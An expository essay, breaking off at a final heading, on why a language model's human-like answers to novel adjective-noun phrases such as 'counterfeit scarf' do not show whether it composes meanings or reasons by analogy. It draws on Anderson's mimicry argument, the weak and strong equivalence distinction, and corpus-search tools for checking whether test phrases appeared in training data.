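# Why human-like answers on novel inputs do not establish how a language model produces them

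## From a human-like answer to a claim about how it was produced

Researchers use questions like "Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?" to study how people and language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, deal with phrases they have not met before. The words *counterfeit scarf* never occur side by side in C4, a very large collection of web text, and most people have probably never come across them. People still tend to agree on the answer, and a language model may well give the same one. That match does not establish that the model reached its answer the way people do, although researchers in linguistics and cognitive science often draw this kind of conclusion.

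Three linked papers by Hayley Ross, Kathryn Davidson and Najoung Kim examine this problem using the scarf phrase and several hundred similar ones. *Fake reefs are sometimes reefs and sometimes not, but are always compositional* (2025), the human-ratings study, collects people's answers. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024), the model study, came out earlier but uses the same ratings and compares them with language models' answers. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025), the analogy study, re-examines the conclusions of both.

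A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. These probabilities come from training on a huge body of text called the pretraining corpus. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the words that actually come next more probable. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives *Definitely* a probability of 0.5 after the scarf question, and then gives *yes* a probability of 0.8 after *Definitely*. The probability of *Definitely yes* is then 0.4.

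In the model study, the researchers described a scale of five answers in the prompt ("Definitely not", "Probably not", "Unsure", "Probably yes", "Definitely yes"), added five worked examples of its use, and recorded the probability of each answer. A researcher can take the most probable answer as the model's reply, or rescale the five probabilities to add up to one and compare them with the shares of people who chose each answer. Neither method shows how the network reached its answers.

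### Three routes to the same yes

Suppose a language model is asked whether a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf, and it replies "Definitely yes". The model could have memorised this answer. Its pretraining corpus might include a page about seized goods whose writer says that a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf. The model would then only have to recall the phrase and its answer. A person who had once had the same conversation could also answer from memory.

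A person or a model can use analogy to judge whether a counterfeit scarf is a scarf, even if the phrase is new to them. Scarves are accessories, like watches and purses. Counterfeit watches and purses count as watches and purses, so a counterfeit scarf is probably a scarf. This method requires stored answers for some familiar phrases and some measure of which things are alike, but not the meaning of *counterfeit*. In the analogy study, Ross and colleagues take this method seriously for people too, because psycholinguists have found that people store common multi-word phrases whole, even ones they could easily build from their parts. People may therefore also store the answers that go with those phrases. Some linguists, including Joan Bybee and Ben Ambridge, hold that analogy is enough to explain how people handle new phrases in general.

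Composition works from the meanings of the words. A thing is counterfeit if somebody made it to pass for the product of a maker who had no part in it. A scarf is a length of cloth for wearing round the neck or head. Being a scarf does not depend on who made the cloth, so a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf. This reasoning uses the meanings of *counterfeit* and *scarf* and a way of combining them, but no other phrase. The philosopher Zoltán Szabó's statement of the principle of compositionality includes that restriction, and analogy breaks it by relying on facts about counterfeit watches and purses.

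All three routes lead to the answer "yes", so the scarf example is a poor way to tell them apart. Other phrases work better because of how adjectives and nouns interact.

### Why the noun matters as much as the adjective

An inference is subsective if the thing an adjective-noun phrase describes is still an instance of the noun (a yellow flower is a flower), and privative if it is not (a counterfeit dollar bill is not a dollar bill). Linguists traditionally apply the two terms to adjectives, and Potts gives the standard definitions in *Adjectives and semantic composition*. An adjective is subsective if ⟦ADJ N⟧ ⊆ ⟦N⟧ for every noun N, and privative if ⟦ADJ N⟧ ∩ ⟦N⟧ = ∅ for every noun N, where ⟦N⟧ is the set of things that N is true of.

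Definitions that must hold for every noun are hard to satisfy. *Fake* is the usual example of a privative adjective, yet a fake watch is typically a watch. Ross points out in *About Hayley* that counterfeit money is not money but counterfeit sneakers are sneakers. *Homemade* is usually subsective, since homemade bread is bread, but it also has exceptions. People judge that homemade money is not money, and they are divided over a homemade cat, which might be knitted or made of cardboard. Ross and colleagues therefore call adjectives "typically" privative or "typically" subsective, and use the terms without "typically" for individual inferences.

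The noun has this influence because it determines which properties a thing must have and which it only tends to have. Most watches come from the firm named on the dial, but a watch that doesn't is still a watch. Money, however, has to come from an issuer with the authority to issue it. Homemade money therefore isn't money, because of where it was made, whereas homemade bread is still bread. Analogy and composition should also give different answers about whether homemade money is money. In nearly all familiar phrases with *homemade*, the thing is still what the noun names, so analogy suggests yes, while combining the meanings of the two words suggests no.

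Even a single phrase can support either answer. In the model study, Ross and colleagues observe that a fake crowd of paid actors might well be a crowd, whereas painted dummies on a film set are less clearly one. Someone asked "Is a fake crowd still a crowd?" without context has to imagine a particular fake crowd before answering, and different people will imagine different ones.

Semanticists also disagree about how composition would work here. The simplest method, taking the things that are both ADJ and N, works for yellow flowers but fails for fake guns. Partee, in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, proposes that supposedly privative adjectives are really subsective and force the noun's meaning to broaden, so that next to *fake*, the word *gun* covers imitation guns as well as real ones. Ross's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Artificial intelligence and fake reefs*, shows that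 the effect extends beyond one class of adjectives (a stone lion is not a living lion) and offers a different method, in which combining the words includes resolving such contradictions. The claim that a model "composes" could therefore refer to any of several processes, all of which work from the meanings of the parts.

### The inference, premise by premise

Written out, the argument from a human-like answer to a human-like process runs as follows.

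1. The item is new to the model.
2. The model's answer to it is human-like.
3. People answer such items by process P.
4. So the model uses process P.

In the scarf example, P is composition. Premises 1 to 3 can all be true while the conclusion is false, since a model might answer by analogy where people compose. The argument is that if a model works as people do, it will answer as people do; it does answer as people do; therefore it works as people do. This infers "A" from "if A then B" and "B", which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine arguments of this general kind, which infer facts about minds from how closely a model's performance approximates people's. In the abstract for a 2021 talk on the paper at the University of Basel, they grant that such an argument may look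 like modus ponens, the valid step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B".

The argument fails as a deduction, but a match with human answers can still be evidence of how the model produced its own. The more likely rival processes were to produce the same match, the weaker that evidence is. They were very likely to produce a yes for the scarf, so that answer is almost no evidence of which process the model used. A firm no to homemade money would be considerably stronger evidence if the phrase was absent from the model's training data.

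Researchers can test premise 1 by searching the pretraining corpus for the exact phrase. For premise 2, they can measure how far the model's five probabilities lie from the shares of people who chose each answer, first on average and then item by item. For premise 3, they can ask people to reason by analogy and see whether their answers change, or give them invented words, for which nobody can have a stored answer. Testing the step to the conclusion requires studying the model and alternatives to it. Researchers can reword the prompt, retrain the model without certain text, or alter the network's internals. They can also build a small program that answers only by analogy and see whether it succeeds and fails on the same items as the model. Comparing that program with people would help test premise 3 as well.

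Premise 3 is contested, although it is the one readers are most likely to accept without question, because it concerns people and seems familiar. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules (2025)* disputes the assumption that what speakers carry over to new phrases must be rules. The paper finds this assumption behind many standard tests of language models, including tests of composition. If the paper is right about people, perfectly human-like answers from a model would be evidence for something other than rule-based composition.

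### What people said about 798 phrases

For these phrases, the case for putting composition into premise 3 rests largely on the human-ratings study. Ross, Kim and Davidson took 102 nouns and 12 adjectives, six of them typically privative (such as *fake*, *counterfeit* and *false*) and six typically subsective (such as *homemade*, *tiny* and *useful*). Of the 1,224 possible pairs, they dropped those that made no sense and kept 798 adjective-noun bigrams (two-word sequences). About 12 people rated each one on the five-point scale from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes". The researchers asked the questions without a surrounding story, because a story alone can settle the answer, and gave no instructions on how to reason.

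People mostly answered yes for the typically subsective adjectives, with exceptions like "homemade cat". For the typically privative ones, answers covered the whole scale, and people disagreed widely about many individual phrases. In a smaller companion experiment, participants first read a setting of about 50 words. Each of 28 bigrams had two settings, one favouring yes and one favouring no, and these were enough to determine the answer for the typically privative adjectives. This suggests that much of the disagreement in the main experiment came from people picturing different things, and less from their understanding the words differently.

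The argument for composition rests on the 180 bigrams that never occur in C4. People still converged on many of these, and overall their ratings varied about as much as those for frequent bigrams. People cannot recall an answer for a phrase they have never met. If they agree without having conferred, they must share some way of working the answer out, and the obvious candidate is combining the meanings of the two words in a common way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* reports a related and much older argument that natural languages must be compositional because people could not otherwise have the linguistic abilities they do.

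The step from "no stored answer" to "a shared way of working it out" seems sound if absence from a web corpus is a fair guide to what people have heard. How much people agreed depends partly on how agreement is defined. For the analogy study, Ross and colleagues required convergent bigrams to have a mean rating of at most 2 or at least 4. Eight ratings of 5 and four of 2 would meet that requirement, with a mean of exactly 4.

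The last step is weaker. People share the meanings of *counterfeit* and *scarf*, but they are also familiar with counterfeit watches and handbags, and drawing on those same cases would make them agree too. Ross remarks in the dissertation that working with language models draws attention to such alternatives. The team tried to distinguish these explanations in the analogy study, and concluded that analogy can account for a large part of the data but that people probably compose meanings as well.

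### Why the process matters

How a model produces its answers matters for phrases that nobody has checked. For the 798 bigrams alone, a table of answers would be enough. A model that answers by analogy should stay human-like wherever the nearest familiar phrases are good guides, but go wrong, perhaps with great confidence, on a phrase like "homemade money". A model that composes should handle that phrase correctly if it has the meanings of both words right. Almost all the systems in the model study firmly rated a homemade cat as a cat, while people's answers were spread over the lower four points of the scale. Those models date from 2024, and current ones may well give more human-like answers about the cat, but that would not by itself show how they would handle the next odd phrase.

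Researchers have also begun to use language models in place of human participants. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) distinguish a behavioural proxy, which reproduces what people do, from an explanatory model, which also helps researchers understand how people do it. An explanatory model has to get the process right, whereas a proxy may only need to match people closely on items like the ones at hand. Even for a proxy, Shah and colleagues pass on a warning that models can reflect the biases of their training data and so give a false impression of how people in general behave.

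Centaur is a language model further trained on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Its makers present it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that the model was trained to match human responses, so a good fit is unsurprising and is not evidence of shared mechanisms.

Another question is whether a model understands the phrase at all. Ross asks on the same web page how anyone would test that, and "what does that even mean?" Some people think that understanding a new phrase means working it out from its parts, so a model that reaches the right answer by a lucky analogy from handbags does not understand it. For others, understanding is just using and judging phrases correctly, and consistently right answers are enough. Ross and colleagues do not choose between these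 views in the model study. They conclude that the models evaluate new phrases on the fly instead of recalling them, but leave open whether they do so by genuine composition or by "some other heuristics".

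## Why different processes can give the same answers

Psychologists faced a version of this problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about what people store when they picture something, such as a letter or their living room. Some held that people store something like a picture, with points laid out in space, while others held that they store propositions, which are abstract statements about the parts of a thing and how they relate. Both camps ran experiments and took the results to support their own view. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not decide between them, because either camp could build a theory that made exactly the same predictions as the other's.

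Stored information affects people's answers only when some process uses it. Any experiment that tests a claim about what people store therefore also tests assumptions about those processes, and changing the assumptions can offset a change in the claim.

### How one theory can mimic another

Anderson describes a theory in terms of three kinds of process. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal representation. Transformation, T, turns one representation into another. Decoding, D, turns the last representation into a response. In the simplest case, the response to S is D(T(E(S))).

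Suppose a rival theorist prefers another kind of representation. The new kind must keep every distinction that the old one makes. More exactly, there must be a one-to-one mapping f from old representations to new ones, a computable inverse f⁻¹ that leads back, and a new encoding E* for which E*(S) = f(E(S)). A full written description of a picture would do, as long as somebody could redraw the picture from it. The rival theorist then defines two new processes:

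- T*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x))), which translates back into the old format, applies the old transformation and translates the result forward again.
- D*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x)), which translates back and applies the old decoding.

Each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, so D*(T*(E*(S))) = D(T(E(S))). The two theories therefore predict the same response to every stimulus, including untested ones. Their steps also match, so they can predict the same response times if the rival system is fast enough to make up for the time it spends translating.

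Anderson offers this recipe only as proof that a mimic exists, and a simpler mimic is often available. His example is an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard in which people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. The further the letter was from upright, the longer they took. On a picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares, turns it a little at a time until it is upright, and compares it with a stored letter. On a propositional theory, the mind holds a list of lines with their lengths and angles, and changes the value for the letter's orientation a little at a time. Both theories predict that people take longer when the tilt is larger.

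Stephen Kosslyn and James Pomerantz objected that a propositional system would not need to turn a letter gradually. It could turn the letter through 180 degrees by reversing all the relations, so that right became left. Anderson replied that the picture theory does not require gradual turning either, since a computer can turn a grid through 180 degrees as easily as through one degree. In both theories, gradual turning is an extra assumption about the process.

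The scarf question is mainly about rival processes, not rival formats, and Anderson is more cautious about processes. He notes that the theorem does not simply carry over to them, because a process has to specify the form of its own input and output. But he thinks there is probably a good deal of indeterminacy there too, since a theorist can make two processes mimic each other by changing the processes around them. For example, analogy with familiar *homemade* phrases would lead to the answer that homemade money is money. A theorist who wants to defend the analogy account can add a step that first restricts the comparison to things that only an authority can issue. The nearest familiar case might then be a counterfeit dollar bill, and analogy would lead to the answer that homemade money is not money.

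### Objections to the theorem's reach

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem does not support his conclusions, and listed five fallacies in the argument. One is the belief that an invertible function relates the states of rival theories. Another is the belief that propositional models deserve equal credibility because they can account for data that support image models. According to Hayes-Roth, differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

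The objection about invertible functions is a strong one, because the theorem covers only representations that keep all the distinctions the original makes, and many realistic theories propose representations that discard some. For example, a memory that records only the adjective of each phrase stores the same thing for *homemade bread* and *homemade money*. No later process can then give the two phrases different answers, so a single pair of differing human judgements is enough to refute the theory. Anderson states this restriction himself, but he thinks it leaves the imagery debate open because theorists on both sides accept that propositions can express everything in a picture.

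Anderson considers the objection that a theory is less credible if it had to be changed to fit a result that its rival predicted. He answers that researchers often only feel that a result follows from a representation. When they do derive it rigorously, they also rely on assumptions about processes, so the credit belongs to the representation and the processes together. This is a fair answer for pictures and propositions in general, but a weaker one for a particular theory that has to be revised after every experiment.

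Zenon Pylyshyn, who favoured propositions in the imagery debate, also rejected Anderson's conclusion. In a conference talk, *Rules and Representations* (1988), he asks the audience to imagine two theories that correctly predict how long people take to respond. One calculates the time from an equation. In the other, the time corresponds to the number of operations the mind performs. Psychologists would prefer the second theory even though both predict the same response times, so they must want more than prediction. Pylyshyn also insists that a claim can be true or false before anyone has invented a way to test it, so failing to find a decisive experiment does not prove that there is no fact to discover.

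He calls two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs by different mechanisms, and strongly equivalent if they produce them in the same way. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* defines strong equivalence as having the same input-output mapping, the same algorithm and the same basic operations for carrying out that algorithm. Its example of weak equivalence is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by fitting people's sentences into templates, and some users were hard to convince that they were not talking to a human. "The model composes, as people do" is a claim of strong equivalence, at least about the algorithm, but a match in answers is evidence of weak equivalence on the items tested.

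To infer the process behind an answer, psychologists look at by-products such as response times and errors. In an experiment from the 1960s, Saul Sternberg had people memorise a short list and then say whether a given item was on it. If they checked the list item by item and stopped on finding the target, they would check only half the list on average before answering yes, but all of it before answering no. Each additional item should then add half as much time to a yes as to a no. Sternberg's participants did not show this difference, which suggested that they always checked the whole list. But by-products can rule out some theories and still leave several possible. A later chapter of the same textbook, *Cognitive Architectures*, uses this experiment to illustrate how psychologists can infer different processes from the same results.

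Response times are less useful with language models. A typical model does about the same amount of computation for each word or part of a word it produces, so a short answer takes about as long whether the question is easy or hard. Errors are more informative, because analogy and composition should fail on different phrases.

### Evidence from outside behaviour

Anderson thought researchers could also use parsimony, efficiency and physiological data to choose between equivalent theories, though he had doubts about each of these criteria.

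A single propositional code is more parsimonious, since one set of laws would then cover both pictures and words. If experiments showed that different laws governed the two, a propositional theorist could still account for that, but only by adding assumptions until the theory became implausible. Anderson notes that considering efficiency leads to the opposite conclusion, and he finds that argument compelling. His example is the programming language LISP, which originally stored everything as lists. Lists can represent grids and strings of text, but processing them in that form is very inefficient, so programmers added special formats for both. By the same reasoning, evolution should have favoured separate codes for spatial, verbal and abstract information. Even with both criteria, Anderson expects researchers to learn at most whether there is more than one code, not what the codes are like.

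Anderson grants that opening the brain and watching it work on pictures or propositions would seem to settle the issue, but the physiological evidence in 1978 was much less direct. Researchers pointed out, for instance, that the right half of the brain is better at spatial tasks. Anderson replied that the right half might simply store the propositions about visual things. David Buller's later *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* gives brain evidence a larger role. It argues that one cannot explain human abilities by computational models while denying that the kinds of state in those models correlate with kinds of brain state.

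A common reason for ignoring physical detail is that very different physical systems can carry out the same function. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, agree that they can but deny that this justifies ignoring the detail. People can play chess with carved pieces or with coconuts in the sand, so being a pawn does not depend on shape. But an observer trying to work out the rules from a game with ordinary pieces would learn something from the identical shapes in the front row. Researchers can record and alter every number inside a language model, which brain scientists cannot do for a brain, although more than one account may still fit what goes on inside the network.

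### A machine that only looks things up

The most extreme example of weak equivalence comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store them in a machine. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It would converse as sensibly as the people who wrote the list, without working anything out. Nobody could build it, because there are far too many possible conversations, but the argument only requires that it be possible in principle. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block uses "psychologism" for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it. On this view, two systems could be identical in all their actual and potential behaviour and still differ in how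 they produce it.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its processes. Whoever is right about what makes something intelligent, the machine produces its responses differently from a person.

It would be easy to build a table that lists every adjective-noun phrase in the human-ratings study next to people's answers. The table would match those answers perfectly without containing the meaning of any word.

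A table like this fails on new inputs. If its maker copied the answers from a body of text that never mentions a counterfeit scarf, the table has no entry for that phrase. (Block's own machine is an exception because its list already contains everything anyone could type, but no real corpus does.) This is the main reason for testing models on new phrases, and a good one, but such tests rule out only a list of the tested items. A program could take the answer for the most similar phrase on its list, or give whichever answer is most common for the adjective. It could also use some feature of the noun that no person would consider. Such programs can answer questions about phrases that have never occurred anywhere, and only some of them work as people do.

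Guest and Martin's point therefore still applies when every item is new. A shared mechanism should produce matching answers, but a different mechanism could produce them too.

### Two rules and eleven questions

Here are two invented rules for answering the question "Is a counterfeit N still an N?" Under the issuer rule, the answer is no if a thing must come from an authorised issuer to be an N, and yes otherwise. Under the paper rule, the answer is no if an N is made of paper, and yes otherwise.

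| Noun after *counterfeit* | Issuer rule | Paper rule |
|---|---|---|
| banknote, postage stamp, birth certificate, diploma, lottery ticket | no | no |
| scarf, watch, handbag, guitar, lipstick | yes | yes |
| coin | no | yes |

The rules agree on the first ten nouns because the official things among them all happen to be paper, and the others are not. If people follow the issuer rule, a model that followed the paper rule would match them on all ten, even if none of the ten phrases occurred in its training data. Its answer would differ from theirs only on the coin. Another fifty nouns like the first ten would not help distinguish the rules. Like the coin, a counterfeit poster would distinguish them, since posters are paper but need no official issuer.

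Someone could defend the paper rule by adding "or is a coin", and the match would be perfect again. This is a small example of Anderson's mimicry. The natural objection is parsimony, because after a few more exceptions, for medals and number plates, the rule would be turning into a list of the things that need an issuer.

### Why hard tests count for more

The paper rule passed the first ten questions because they were easy enough for many different rules to pass. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argue that harder tasks have fewer workable solutions, so systems that succeed at them are more likely to resemble each other inside. They call this the contravariance principle. It is probably the best argument for inferring something about mechanism from human-like answers. If a model matched people's answers on coins, posters, homemade money and fake crowds, and changed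 its answers when the context changed, that would rule out the paper rule and most rules like it. It would not rule out the mimics in Anderson's theorem, but many of them would be contrived, and nobody has a reason to expect training to produce them.

The number of possible solutions to a task depends on what the solver has to work with. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, estimate that children encounter at most about ten million words or word-pieces a year. At that rate, a twenty-year-old would have encountered 200 million. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from 300 billion, or 1,500 times as many. A task that forces people to work something out from very little may not force a model with that much text to do the same. Kodner and colleagues think we can learn about as much about human language from such models as we can learn about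 how birds fly from airplanes. Their comparison still allows for some similarity, since airplanes meet the same basic demand of flight as birds do, moving air over wings to stay up, though they do it without flapping.

Success at many tasks also does not prove that a model does them all in the same way. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, point out that a large network may have room for two smaller networks that handle different tasks, plus a mechanism that sends each input to the right one. A model could similarly get a high overall score by composing the meanings of some phrases and handling others by analogy.

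### Putting numbers on a match

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, quantifies how much less a match counts as evidence when rival explanations also predicted it. The new odds between two explanations equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed answer under one explanation divided by its probability under the other.

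Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher initially considers composition and analogy equally likely. A model that composes would answer yes about the counterfeit scarf with probability 0.95, and one that uses analogy would do so with probability 0.90. A yes therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and raises the probability of composition from 50 to about 51 per cent. For homemade money, suppose a composing model would give a firm no with probability 0.9 and an analogy model with probability 0.1. A firm no then has a ratio of 9 and raises the probability of composition from 50 to 90 per cent.

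Ten yes answers to ten phrases like *counterfeit scarf* would have a combined ratio of about 1.7, much lower than the ratio for the single answer about money. Even 1.7 is too high, because it assumes the ten answers are independent. If counterfeit handbags are a good guide to scarves, they are probably a good guide to gloves and belts too.

The 90 per cent figure also assumes that there are only two possible explanations. Suppose a third, equally likely at the start, is that the model has simply learned to say no whenever a word for making things oneself comes before a word for money. If this would also produce a firm no with probability 0.9, the probability of composition falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9), or 47 per cent. The answer is still strong evidence against plain analogy, but it doesn't distinguish composition from the third explanation. Researchers can only include the explanations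 they have thought of, so a calculation like this tends to overstate the probability of the one they favour.

The way companies develop models can weaken the evidence further. Chemla and Nefdt describe two rounds of optimisation. Training adjusts a model, and developers and researchers then keep and improve the models that do best on benchmarks, many of which test for human-like command of language. A process that would not have produced human-like answers by itself may do so once developers have discarded or corrected the versions that failed. If this raises the probability of a firm no under analogy from 0.1 to 0.6, the ratio for homemade money falls from 9 to 1.5, and the same answer raises the probability of composition to only 60 per cent. Obscure phrases that no benchmark covers should be less affected, although a model may still have improved on them through training on similar ones.

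### Does a mismatch prove a different mechanism?

Guest and Martin's conditional does allow a valid conclusion when answers differ. If a shared mechanism guarantees matching answers, and the answers do not match, then the mechanism is not shared. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) rely on this asymmetry in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, stating that similar behaviour does not imply shared mechanisms, but that divergences "do imply distinct underlying mechanisms".

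Sun and colleagues had 12 language models choose between a standard and a premium version of everyday products, such as a chef's knife. Before some of the questions, a short text presented the purchase as a pleasure or as a practical matter. According to a theory by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, such a context changes which kind of purchase people take it to be, and therefore how much weight they give to price and quality. The models' choices looked human. All 12 picked the premium version more often when the purchase was presented as a pleasure, on average more than twice as often as when it was presented as practical. Sun and colleagues then varied prices and quality slightly to estimate the weights behind the choices, which they could do for ten of the models. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and context showed the predicted pattern of less weight on price and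 more on quality. Another 12 per cent showed the reverse on both counts, and the rest were human-like on only one.

This is an example of similar choices with different underlying patterns, but concluding that the mechanisms differ requires more evidence. Sun and colleagues based their predictions on the theory and on earlier studies of people, and did not ask human participants the same questions. A mismatch could therefore mean that the models differ from people, or that people would not follow the theory on these questions either. They acknowledge the missing comparison, and in one place make their conclusion conditional on the theory being right about people.

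Two systems can take the same steps and still answer the same question differently, because they may have stored different information. For example, two people may both interpret "counterfeit scarf" by combining the meanings of its words, but they will disagree about a counterfeit scarf if one of them thinks that *counterfeit* means "torn". If a mechanism includes the stored information, then two systems that reliably answer the same question differently must have different mechanisms, even if their steps are the same.

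The conditions of a test can also hide a shared ability. Linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or is able to do, from performance, which is what they actually do on a given occasion. Someone who knows English grammar can still lose track of a long sentence when tired. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applies this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. Tiny changes to an image can make a computer program label it differently while people notice nothing. The two may still recognise objects in the same way, because the program receives the exact value of every pixel, while the human eye may be unable to detect the change. Firestone recommends giving people and machines the same limitations before comparing them. Similarly, a language model might handle the meaning of *homemade cat* as people do but use the five-point scale differently, for example by avoiding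 its middle.

The distinction can become an excuse for any mismatch, so whoever appeals to it should name the limitation and show that removing it makes the mismatch disappear. Sun and colleagues ran something close to this test by letting four Qwen 3 models write out their reasoning before choosing. In one type of context, an almost direct instruction to think about enjoyment or practicality, all four models weighted price and quality as the theory predicts, which they had not done without the reasoning. In the other types of context, reasoning had inconsistent effects, so a lack of room to reason does not explain those mismatches.

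## Checking that the inputs are new to the model

The argument from human-like answers assumes that the item is new to the model. Researchers usually check this by searching the pretraining corpus for the exact words, or by searching a different corpus if the real one is secret. They can also invent words, or train a model themselves and keep certain words out of certain roles in its training data. These methods can show that a particular string is missing, but it is much harder to show that nothing equivalent was there.

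### Searching trillions of words

Reading through a whole corpus for every phrase would take far too long, so search tools sort the text in advance. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, use a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the tiny corpus "a fake watch is a watch", the sorted list is:

1. a fake watch is a watch
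2. a watch
3. fake watch is a watch
4. is a watch
5. watch
6. watch is a watch

All occurrences of a string are next to each other in such a list, so the tool only has to find where they begin and end. *Watch* appears twice. *Fake scarf* would come between the second and third lines, but it isn't there, so its count is zero. Infini-gram counts a string in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in less than 20 milliseconds on average. Its public version covers several open corpora, including C4 and the Pile.

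Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, compressed the index enough to make 46 terabytes of text searchable. Their tool finds only exact, case-sensitive matches, so a search for *counterfeit scarf* would miss "Counterfeit scarf" at the start of a sentence, as well as "counterfeit scarves" and "counterfeit silk scarf". A careful researcher would search for all of these, but the counts still would not show whether any of the texts says that a counterfeit scarf is a scarf.

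OLMoTrace works in the opposite direction, from a model's response back to its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it for the OLMo models, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI publishes in full, including the data used after pretraining to teach the models such things as following instructions. The tool highlights passages of the response that occur word for word in the data, but only the most unusual ones, so a phrase that isn't highlighted may still be in the data. It also joins overlapping matches, and *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the full joined passage may not occur anywhere in the data. Liu and colleagues warn that even a genuine match does not show that the matching document caused the response.

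A newer tool, *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026), also finds near matches, in which words are swapped, added or left out. It represents each word by a list of numbers that is similar for related words. In the team's corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" occurs 95,816 times, so counting only the first phrase would underestimate a model's exposure more than a hundredfold. The team also checked 2,564 benchmark questions. Exact search flagged 338 of them as present in the corpus, and the new tool flagged another 36, of which 29 were genuine matches. One was a maths problem that appeared with different numbers, followed by its solution. Because the tool compares single words, it cannot match "U.S." with "United States", and it would probably not connect *counterfeit scarf* with a sentence about a scarf with a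 forged label.

### Stand-ins for secret corpora

In the model study, Ross and colleagues could not search the training data of the Llama, Mixtral and Qwen models they tested because the companies had not disclosed it. They searched C4 instead and treated the 180 bigrams that never occur there as new to the models.

C4 contains about 200 billion tokens, which is small by current standards. Suppose a phrase occurs on average once in every two trillion tokens of web text. The expected number of occurrences in C4 is then 0.1, and if occurrences are independent, there is about a 90 per cent chance (e^(−0.1)) that the phrase doesn't appear in C4 at all. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained some versions of Llama 4 on 30 trillion tokens. A corpus of that size would contain the phrase about 15 times.

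Which texts a corpus includes also matters. Xu and colleagues counted a benchmark question as contaminated if at least 80 per cent of its 50-character stretches occurred in a corpus. By this measure, the Pile contained 1.4 per cent of the science questions in ARC-Challenge, while DCLM-baseline, a filtered web collection about 13 times as large, contained 32.6 per cent. Size cannot explain all such differences. Two web crawls of similar size, both from the same few months of early 2025, contained 2.7 per cent and 33 per cent of the questions in SQuAD, a reading test.

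A count of zero in C4 is therefore better evidence that a phrase is rare than that it was absent from a model's training data. *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile* (2023), which tests GPT-3 on noun pairs, acknowledges this by calling its phrases "novel or rare". One of its test sets allowed phrases that occur up to 250 times in C4.

### Invented and withheld words

Researchers can be surer that inputs are new to a model if they choose one whose training corpus is public and make up words that are not in it. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) did this in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* with GPT-J, which was trained on the Pile. They made up 200 adjectives, such as *friquish* and *cormasive*, to test whether the model would turn them into nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*. They confirmed that neither the adjectives nor the nouns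 formed with either suffix occurred in the Pile.

The parts of these words are still familiar to a language model, which processes text in fragments. *Friquish*, for example, shares its ending with *selfish* and hundreds of other adjectives. This overlap is useful to Hofmann and colleagues, who want to know how a model extends familiar endings to new words. But it means that an invented word is not entirely new to the model, even if its count is zero.

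Another method is to withhold a familiar word from one grammatical role. In *COGS* (2020), a test in which models translate sentences into logical formulas, *hedgehog* appears in training only as part of a subject, as in "The hedgehog saw the cat". The test uses it as an object, as in "The cat saw the hedgehog". This use is new to a model trained only on the COGS training sentences, but a pretrained model's training data almost certainly included *hedgehog* as an object.

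In 2022, Najoung Kim, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky measured how seeing the test words in pretraining affects the accuracy of T5, a model pretrained on C4. They replaced words like *hedgehog* with invented ones like *bahufowu*, after checking that the invented words did not appear in C4. T5's accuracy fell from 83 per cent to between 64 and 69 per cent, and they concluded that earlier work had overestimated how well pretrained models generalise. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) also found a sharp drop for pretrained models, but none for models without pretraining.

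Some of the drop probably came from the strangeness of the new words. Kim and her colleagues also tested the invented words in the same roles as in training, where the model did not have to recombine anything. Accuracy still fell from 97 per cent to between 70 and 78 per cent, about as low as for the same words in new roles. When they instead gave T5 entirely new vocabulary entries, with no familiar fragments, accuracy in the best version of the test was 79 per cent in familiar roles but only 37 per cent in new ones. This gap is better evidence of a problem with recombination itself.

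### The same content in other words

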